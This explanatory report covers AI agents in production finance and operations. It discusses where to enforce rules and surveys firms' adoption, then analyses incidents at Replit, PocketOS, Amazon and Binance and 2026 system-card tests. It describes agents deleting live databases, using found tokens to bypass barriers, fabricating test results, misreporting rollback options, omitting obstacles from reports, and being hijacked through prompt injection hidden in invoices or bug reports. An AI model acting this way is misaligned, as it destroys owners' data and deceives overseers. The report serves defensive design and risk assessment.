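# AI agents in production workflows: permissions, monitoring and policy for systems that touch money and operations

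## What is an AI agent in a production workflow, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. A language model on its own, of the kind behind ChatGPT, responds to text with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent built on the same model can look up a record, change it, check the result and try something else if the change failed. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by specialists from European banks and insurers, calls this a shift from "AI that answers" to "AI that acts". Some agents follow a nearly fixed sequence of steps and choose little more than their search terms, while others receive a goal and work out the steps themselves.

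Many organisations now run agents on production systems, the live systems that the organisation or its customers depend on, such as an accounting ledger or the server behind a web shop. A mistake that would waste a few hours in a test copy of the ledger would change what the company's books show if made in the live one.

### The parts of an agent

The model can act on these systems only through tool calls, which are structured requests to read or change something outside the model ("fetch purchase order 4471"). The agent software, an ordinary program around the model, handles these requests. It gives the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. When the model produces a tool call, the agent software runs or refuses it, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished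 or the agent software stops the loop.

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes how a badly formatted tool call or a missed result in this loop could derail an early agent's whole task. Newer agents work in a lasting workspace with files, logs, a web browser and a command line. They can use it to keep track of a long job and recover from a failed step, but it also gives them more things to change.

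To act on a system, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that establishes who is making a request and what they may do. An agent's reach therefore depends on its tools and credentials, and very little on its instructions. If a tool called "look up supplier" runs with an administrator's credential, a fault in that tool can expose everything the administrator can access.

### One invoice, from email to bank

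A wholesaler might use an agent to read supplier invoices from email, match them to purchase orders, update the ledger and prepare payments. Software companies already sell software that does much of this. Microsoft's Payables Agent for its Business Central accounting software drafts purchase invoices from emailed ones, and a person reviews and approves each draft before it is posted. The wholesaler's agent would post matched invoices itself.

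Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 200 office chairs at £42 each, £8,400 in all.

1. The agent software finds the message in the invoice mailbox and passes the email and the text of the attached PDF to the model. From here on, the model is working with words that someone outside the company wrote.
2. The model picks out the supplier's name, the amount, the invoice number and the order number. It then makes a tool call to look up the supplier, and the agent software runs the lookup with the agent's credential.
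3. Two more tool calls fetch the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Accountants call the comparison of invoice, order and delivery three-way matching, and according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, Microsoft's product gained it in version 27.3. Here the warehouse record shows only 190 chairs. A fixed script would stop with an error. The agent can hold the invoice, query the supplier or ask the warehouse, and it asks the warehouse, which has just found the last ten.
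4. The agent drafts the invoice in the ledger, chooses an accounting code and posts it. The draft committed the wholesaler to nothing, but the posted entry records a debt of £8,400.
5. The agent adds the debt to Friday's payment batch. The accounting system fills in the bank account number from the supplier's record.
6. A finance manager releases the batch, the accounting system sends the instruction to the bank, and the money leaves.

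The agent holds no credential for the bank, and a person releases the money. But the batch in step 5 uses whatever account number the supplier's record contains, so an agent with permission to edit supplier records can still redirect a payment. The manager on Friday would see a familiar name and the right amount. Microsoft's documentation lists creating a new vendor among the agent's high-risk actions, along with turning a draft into a purchase invoice. The same reasoning probably applies to any edit of an existing vendor's bank details.

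An agent can misread a figure, as a clerk can. Prompt injection is a failure more particular to agents, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows their instructions. EFR's example is an "invoice" attachment with hidden instructions to delete audit logs once the agent has processed it.

An agent overreaches when, to complete its task, it takes an action beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. For example, an invoice agent overreaches if it finds no purchase order and creates one so that the match succeeds.

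### Four places for a rule

The wholesaler will want a rule that the agent must not change a supplier's bank details, and can put that rule in the prompt, the agent software, the permission system or the target system.

The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with each task. A rule is easy to add there, and a well-trained model will follow it most of the time. But the model takes in the rule as text, alongside the email and the PDF, and its next output depends on all of them together. A paragraph that an attacker has put in the PDF can lead the model to break the rule, and so can the model's tendency to try to finish the task. If the model produces the forbidden tool call, nothing in the prompt can stop the call from running.

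Programmers can enforce the rule in the agent software's code. They can leave out the tool that edits supplier records, or keep it and add a check that rejects any call that changes an account number. The check gives the same result for the same call, whatever the model has read. EFR recommends such checks on amounts and payees before sensitive tool calls, and warns institutions not to rely on the model's reasoning alone.

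The permission system decides what each credential allows. If the agent's credential can read supplier records but not write to them, an edit fails even if the agent software has a bug or the agent writes its own program to get around a missing tool. Permissions tend to be coarse, though. Most systems can easily express "may create payments", but a limit such as "up to £10,000 a day" often needs a check outside the permission system.

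The target system is the ledger, database or bank that the agent acts on. The wholesaler's accounting system might hold every change of bank details until a second person confirms it, whether a clerk or an agent made the change. Some payment systems also accept an idempotency key, a unique label on a request, and refuse to act twice on the same label, so an agent that retries a request after losing its connection pays only once. Rules set in the target system cover every route into it, but a company that buys its accounting software can use only the rules the vendor has built.

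Microsoft's product separates an agent's instructions from its permissions. The instructions sit in the agent's code, where users cannot see them, according to Microsoft. The customer separately assigns the permissions and the profile that determine which parts of the accounting system the agent can open. Microsoft's installation guide says that only people with a specific right to configure agents can change that set-up. That right also deserves care, since whoever holds it can widen the agent's reach.

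EFR describes a case that uses several of these places together. An attacker manipulates a bank's customer-service agent into sending a large "refund" to an outside account. In the protected version, only an agent identity with explicit permission can call the refund tool, and a rule engine blocks any refund call that changes the receiving account or exceeds a threshold. The bank also logs every attempt and raises an alert. The attacker may still fool the model, but the transfer fails.

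Enforcing a rule does not help if the rule is wrong. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte warn that misconfigured permissions could lead to unintended document changes, unauthorised access to data, or endless task loops that are hard to detect and harder to undo. The prompt is still useful for instructions that call for judgement and so cannot be written as permissions, such as querying any invoice that looks unlike the supplier's usual business.

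### What an error costs

How strict the rules should be depends on how much harm a mistake can do and whether anyone can undo it. The right level of strictness differs across the three broad settings where agents work.

An accountant can usually reverse a wrong ledger entry by posting a correcting one, which takes some staff time, provided nobody has relied on the figures in the meantime. But the company needs the bank's help or the recipient's goodwill to recover a mistaken payment. An agent that only reads data can also do irreversible harm. EFR, for example, describes an insurer's claims agent that looks up medical records unrelated to the claim to "improve reasoning".

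Operational systems are the servers, databases and software that keep a business running. An agent doing a minor task there can cause a large loss if it makes a bad change, because the cost grows for as long as the system is down. Whether staff can undo the damage depends mostly on what they did beforehand. They can restore a settings file in seconds if they kept the old version, but they can recover a deleted database only from a backup that the agent could not delete.

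When an agent deals with customers, a single error is usually small, but the company can't take it back once the customer has read it. Staff can send a correction, but if the agent promised a refund, the company may have to pay it or argue about it. An agent that gets the returns policy wrong will repeat the mistake in every conversation about returns.

Speed makes all of this worse. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that the new risks come primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). A clerk who misunderstands a supplier's terms might get three invoices wrong before a colleague notices, whereas an agent could repeat the mistake across a month's invoices.

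The setting alone is a poor guide to what an agent should be free to do. A draft entry and a bank transfer both belong to finance, but the draft entry hardly matters. EFR's suggested controls depend instead on whether the action can be undone. They are an undo path where possible and otherwise a two-phase commit, in which the systems involved first prepare a change and carry it out only after all of them have confirmed.

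### How far finance firms have gone

Financial firms seem to have drawn a similar line. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them answered the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of these agents support human decisions. About 46% of firms had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Agents for office productivity and for writing code were the most common, while 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting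 plans for the coming year. By that measure, the wholesaler's agent is already relatively bold, though it stops just short of initiating a payment.

An earlier, broader survey found a lower figure. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at a more mature stage. The researchers collected responses between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Digital Today, so the gap may partly reflect a few months of growth, and may also reflect who answers a regulator's long questionnaire.

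Figures on autonomy are harder to compare. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The gap between that figure and the UK's 2% probably reflects different definitions of autonomy. An agent that posts matched invoices under fixed rules is autonomous under a loose definition but falls well short of the UK regulators' top category.

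### Why older policies leave gaps

Most organisations already have rules for chatbots and for automation, but neither set fits agents. Goss and colleagues name three attributes that distinguish agents: they choose their own approach to a goal, they connect to tools, data and other agents, and they operate with little or no supervision. A conventional automation script has only the last two attributes, while a chatbot has something like the first, but only in choosing its words.

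A chatbot policy governs text, typically by forbidding staff to paste in confidential data and requiring them to check an answer before using it. The second rule depends on a person checking the output before it has any effect. When the wholesaler's agent posts an invoice, that action takes effect immediately, and a policy about checking text doesn't specify which ledgers the agent may write to or whose credential it uses.

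Automation policies cover credentials and live systems, but their weakness is that they assume someone knows the steps in advance. A team can test every branch of a script, approve it and require a new review whenever a programmer changes the code. An agent can take a step that nobody listed or tested, such as asking the warehouse about ten missing chairs. Its behaviour can also change when the model's developer updates the model, even if the company's own code stays the same. EFR warns of these upstream changes and of gradual "drift", in which an agent's effective autonomy comes to exceed what the institution approved.

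Regulators also see firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems "empowered and trained to take them", as *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, puts it. The review nonetheless advises against rushing to write new rules. Goss and colleagues likewise advise banks to extend their existing risk frameworks. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the UK survey in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

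## What have agents done wrong in live systems?

The best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026 involve agents that write and run software. The Bank of England's survey found that coding agents are among the most common kinds. They can work with the full access of the engineer who starts them. None of the four cases below involves an invoice agent, but the wholesaler's agent also holds credentials and may also try to finish a task in a way nobody wanted.

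Incidents have four recurring causes. The agent may overreach, or an outsider may hijack it through planted text or stolen access. It may have excessive credentials that let it touch things its task does not require. Or a person may make an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong setting, that the agent acts on before anyone notices. Most incidents have more than one cause, and the companies involved often dispute which one mattered.

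### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been using it for nine days to build a web application. The application and its database were both inside Replit, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could change the live database directly.

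Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the production system, but the agent deleted the database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent about the deletion, it replied that it had run commands without permission. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". These statements, which press coverage treated as a confession, are much weaker evidence than a log of the commands, because a model generates them in the same way as any other text. The agent had also reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Replit's own quick-start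 guide described a rollback that reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on the data, but Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

Since the agent's commands still ran, the freeze was evidently only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. At the end of each month, the wholesaler's accountants can likewise tell the invoice agent to stop posting to that month, or they can lock the month in the accounting system so that the ledger rejects new entries. Replit could have given its agent read-only access to the live database, or a test copy to work on instead. Either would have prevented the deletion, whatever text the model produced.

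### PocketOS: a key in an unrelated file

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working elsewhere.

A Claude-powered Cursor agent had a task involving PocketOS's staging system, a test copy, when its credential did not match, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. In an unrelated file, the agent found a token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The same call also deleted the backups stored with it, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

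This is a clear case of overreach because the agent got round an obstacle with a key that nobody had given it for the job. The wholesaler would face the same failure if its agent could not add a debt to the payment batch and instead paid the supplier directly, using the finance manager's bank login it had found in a shared folder.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. Crane has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, since PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Still, the complaint about Railway has some force. A token limited to the test system would have stopped the deletion. Even without one, backups that the token could not access would have made the deletion much less damaging.

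Railway restored the database and backups within days, after first indicating that it could not recover them, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. Early accounts therefore overstate the lasting damage. For example, the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". The lasting harm to PocketOS was probably the 30 hours during which rental firms had to manage without their booking records.

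In both cases recovery depended on a feature of the hosting company's platform. Neither owner seems to have had a separate backup ready to restore.

### Amazon: the agent's choice or the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's proposed changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer in this case had broader permissions than usual.

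Amazon rejects this account of the cause. In a public statement it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon disputes the cause and the scale, but its statement does not deny that an AI tool made the change, and the newspaper's sources agree that the engineer's permissions were unusually broad. The remaining dispute is whether to call the agent's choice or the permission behind it the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. It is less clear that an experienced engineer would have done so to fix a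 fault in a live service, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has a commercial reason to avoid that question.

For an organisation setting its own rules, Amazon's remedy matters more than the dispute. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so a second engineer must agree before any person or agent gets in. That would probably have stopped the December change, whichever account is correct. It also takes up a colleague's time whenever someone needs access, even during an urgent repair.

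A second alleged incident is harder to assess. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had also been involved in an outage. Amazon first called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In a later Financial Times story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, it said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure. Amazon never published its internal report on the December outage, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot settle what happened in either incident.

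### Binance: an intruder inherits the company's AI tool

The largest loss in the record was a theft in which an AI tool played only a part. In October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

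The campaign began in June, when a Binance employee trying to install a popular AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered installer. The employee worked on the team that develops the company's wallets, which hold and move its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team.

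In September a second engineer went through a fake job interview that included an online meeting with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company. The engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code that gave the hackers control of the computer. On October 20 the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

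The theft came nine days later. The attackers used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to move 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then started on bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate, but suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers. While the theft was under way, staff had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

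Binance says about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, a little under half, is frozen. Freezing stops the thieves from moving the money but does not by itself return it. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, promised to cover all losses from the company's own funds and an emergency reserve. The notice pointed to a single engineer's compromised laptop. Four days later, the company described "a sophisticated, multi-stage campaign" and listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

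The AI coding tool in June was bait, and a fake installer for any other popular program would have worked as well. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, therefore overstates AI's role by attributing the hack to vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore: "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI ..." Segal lists the other parts of the attack as a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission (the right to put new code into a live system). Security teams have dealt with all of these for years, and none of them needed a language model.

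Segal is persuasive about what was new in the attack but does not show that the attackers needed it. They already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the wallet developers by an older method. Neither Segal nor The Korea Times account explains what the AI tool did or how much freedom it had, so it may not have been an agent in the full sense.

Even so, agents carry the same risk. An intruder who takes over a clerk's laptop at the wholesaler could give the invoice agent instructions in the clerk's name. The intruder could then do anything the agent is allowed to do, including things the clerk could not. If the agent can edit supplier records and the clerk cannot, the intruder could use the agent to redirect payments.

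Binance co-chief executive Yi He has since said that some permissions loosened during the year's push to adopt AI, though the company has not explicitly linked this to the theft. She made the comment in late November, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The company is now restricting staff to the information their jobs require and has invited three outside security firms to audit it. Tight permissions can slow staff down, so companies that want quick results from AI will feel pressure to relax them.

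Several controls could have reduced the loss. Segal recommends running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that staff can delete afterwards. Segal also argues that companies should promise in advance not to punish an employee who runs something dangerous while job hunting, because otherwise the employee has a reason to keep quiet. An hourly cap on withdrawals from the wallets would have limited the loss even if both of those measures had failed, though it would also have delayed some large legitimate withdrawals. A rehearsed way to revoke authorisations would have saved time on the night (see the later discussion of stopping agents).

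### Hijacking by planted text

The Binance attackers reached the AI tool through a stolen computer. Prompt injection doesn't require a break-in, because the attacker only has to get the agent to read some text. Nobody has reported prompt injection in any of the four incidents, but that is weak reassurance. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes authorised attacks on two commercial agent products in 2025. In one, the person who approved the agent's work could not see instructions hidden in a bug report, but the agent could read and follow them. The researchers attacked a copy that the developers had isolated from their live service, so nobody suffered a loss. An attacker could use an invoice from an unknown sender in much the same way as the bug report.

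### Which cause matters most

Sorting the incidents by cause gives the following picture.

| Incident | Overreach | Hijacking | Excessive credentials | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted data during a freeze | None reported | Could change the live database | Relied on an instruction to enforce the freeze |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Deleted and rebuilt a live environment, according to the Financial Times' sources | None reported | Engineer's role had overly broad permissions | Misconfigured the role, which Amazon calls the cause |
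| PocketOS, April 2026 | Used a token it had found to get past an obstacle | None reported | Token could delete live data and backups | Left the token in a readable file |
| Binance, October 2026 | None reported | Intruders used an internal AI tool | Over-broad deployment permission, according to Segal | Two engineers installed tampered software |

Excessive credentials appear in every row, but this is partly hindsight. An agent can do only the damage that its credentials allow, so almost any incident will look like a permissions failure afterwards. A fairer test is whether the task needed the permission. PocketOS's agent did not need to delete production data to work on a test system, and Replit's did not need to change anything during a freeze. In those two cases, a narrower credential would have had almost no downside for the owner.

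Binance is different because it can't take the permission away. Somebody at an exchange must be able to move cryptocurrency out of its wallets, just as somebody at the wholesaler must be able to pay suppliers. So Binance has to rely on limits on amounts and a second person's consent for protection.

Human error also appears in every row, and in three of the four cases it came before the AI did anything. A company can't count on staff never leaving a token in the wrong file, but it can limit what the token is able to do. The agents' speed made such limits more important. A person who found PocketOS's token might have stopped to ask what the volume contained, but the agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, which left no time for anyone to step in.

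### What nobody has counted

These four cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Lemkin and Crane posted about their own losses on social media. Amazon's outage became known because employees talked to a newspaper, and Binance could hardly have hidden the disappearance of $6.3 billion. A company that loses a day's work to an agent and restores it from a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

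Dramatic failures are also easier to notice. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but an invoice posted to the wrong account may stay in the ledger until an auditor finds it, if one ever does. Recorded failures therefore probably include a disproportionate share of deletions and too few small, slow errors, which may be the more likely kind for an invoice agent.

No one publishes the number of agent runs that went well, so the recorded incidents cannot give a failure rate or show whether agents make more mistakes than the people they replace. Even a rise in incidents inside one company can be hard to interpret. Amazon engineers reported more urgent incidents each day, according to the Financial Times, but they attributed the increase to job cuts.

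These incidents are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. One case shows that an agent can find a stray credential and use it, and an organisation can search its own files for such credentials without knowing how often this happens elsewhere. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used, and developers' own tests give some indication of whether the same faults persist.

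## What do the frontier models of 2026 change?

In their developers' tests, the models of late 2026 overreach less often than their predecessors and are harder to hijack with planted text. Both problems remain, though, and OpenAI's newest models are worse than its earlier ones at mentioning what went wrong during a job.

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its test results and known faults. Developers have an interest in reporting good results for their own products, but the cards also include many embarrassing ones, some of them supplied by outside testers. The models discussed here are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and its successors Fable 5.1 and 5.2, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (November).

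### Overreach

Fable 5 runs on the most capable model that Anthropic had trained by June 2026, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the model's conduct as slightly worse than that of Claude Mythos Preview, roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.8 and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic studied the model's internal activity during such actions and found signs that the model registers them as transgressive while it carries them out. If so, a clearer rule in the prompt will probably not fix the problem, because the model already recognises that it is doing something wrong.

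OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for the same fault. Testers had several models work in realistic office software for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. They made the instructions ambiguous, the records easy to confuse and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to finish every task. They ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

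| Rate of unwanted outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

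On transactions, the older model with the policy did almost as well as the newer model without it. Adding written instructions therefore helped nearly as much as moving to a new generation of model, and cost far less. The remaining failures are still a problem for a finance department, because Astra's two highest failure rates under the policy are for money and data. These tasks were designed as traps, so ordinary work would produce fewer failures, but the table doesn't show how many fewer.

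Another of OpenAI's tests resembles the PocketOS incident, in which an agent hit a credential error and looked for another key. Each run starts just after the agent has hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra had not trained on it. The barriers mostly guarded low-stakes things, and OpenAI switched off the outer safeguards that might have caught the attempts.

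Astra did better when the refusal was explicit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use a second model to review risky commands, and the refusal message includes an instruction not to try anything similar. Sol disobeyed that instruction in 5% of runs, usually by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap between Astra's results suggests an easy improvement to the wholesaler's agent software. When it rejects a change of bank details, it could return a message that the change is forbidden instead of only an error code.

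OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and let each model continue from there, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for Sol (about 1 task in 740) and 34 for Astra (about 1 in 1,600).

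Astra, however, was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one replay, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action across the connected systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. A newer model from a different company therefore still searches for credentials, the behavior that led to the destruction of PocketOS's database. The second replay also shows that an agent allowed to configure other agents can give them excessive permissions.

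A model can score perfectly on one test and poorly on a similar one. After OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems during a hacking exercise, the company built a test that placed a tempting but forbidden target next to very hard exercises. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, showed why. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

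The Institute also found that Astra often asked the user before acting, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An agent that asks for permission in a chat window could therefore treat a finance manager's out-of-office reply as approval. It is safer to have the agent software check a record of consent than to have the model interpret consent from text.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on a computer-use test where lower is better: 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. It gives no score for a Google model. Astra came first on a test that OpenAI wrote, and three months earlier Anthropic had reported that its own new model behaved better than other developers' models. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is more convincing, since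 OpenAI had no reason to favor a competitor's update.

Anthropic kept its overall rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Fable 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed reviews of system cards. That rating is a judgement about the model as a whole, and a company cannot use it to estimate how many invoices the model will post wrongly.

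### What an injection rate measures

OpenAI reports a prompt injection success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. This is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged across scenarios, not the chance that a single malicious email gets through. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%. The benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It uses 1,810 attacks selected from those submitted to Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, with aims that included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

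If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would mean that 1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 8.5%, so *p* would be about 0.6%. The average chance per attempt is higher if a few weak spots account for most of the successes, which seems likely. The number of attempts matters about as much as the model, because a fraudster who is unlikely to succeed by emailing the wholesaler one invoice can send fifteen.

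In OpenAI's internal tests, which count single attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of those hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI could truthfully report a failure rate of either 0.21% or 8.5% for Astra, because the two tests use different attacks and count the results differently. A buyer comparing vendors has to ask how many attempts the attacker had and who chose the attacks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely followed malicious instructions that a user typed directly, but did so more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. This makes a supplier's PDF a riskier source of such instructions than a user's message.

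Anthropic's models do better here. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different selections of attacks, so the exact gap between 2.0% and 8.5% doesn't mean much, but the order is probably right. *GPT-6 Astra* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's card, puts Fable 5.1 roughly ten times ahead of Astra in resisting injection.

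That reverses the ranking on OpenAI's test of computer use. A company might reasonably choose the model that is harder to hijack for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and the other model for an agent that repairs servers and reads only internal logs.

The best result in this group depended as much on ordinary software as on the model. When Opus 5 used a web browser without extra protection, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. Turning on a feature called Auto Mode cut the rate for Opus 5 to zero. Auto Mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. It belongs to Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Cowork, and a company that connects the same model to its own agent software should not assume it gets the same protection. The zero rate also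 covers only the attacks in that test, and attackers will write new ones. Designs that limit what a successful injection can do, discussed later, are useful whatever the rate.

### Leaving out the obstacle

Busy managers often read only an agent's report on its own work, and that report can be wrong. The Replit agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. Fable 5 had milder versions of the same problem. For example, Anthropic documents that the model reported a software release as healthy without enough checking, and on another occasion claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review.

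GPT-6 Astra seemed to report its work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misleading responses, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the testers disabled a search tool that the task needed, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to disclose the problem.

Its successor lost some of that gain. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. But OpenAI said they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls such an omission, for example not mentioning a missing file, "blocker deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the omissions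 rose in two tests and that instructions added to Codex reduce them substantially. It also reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

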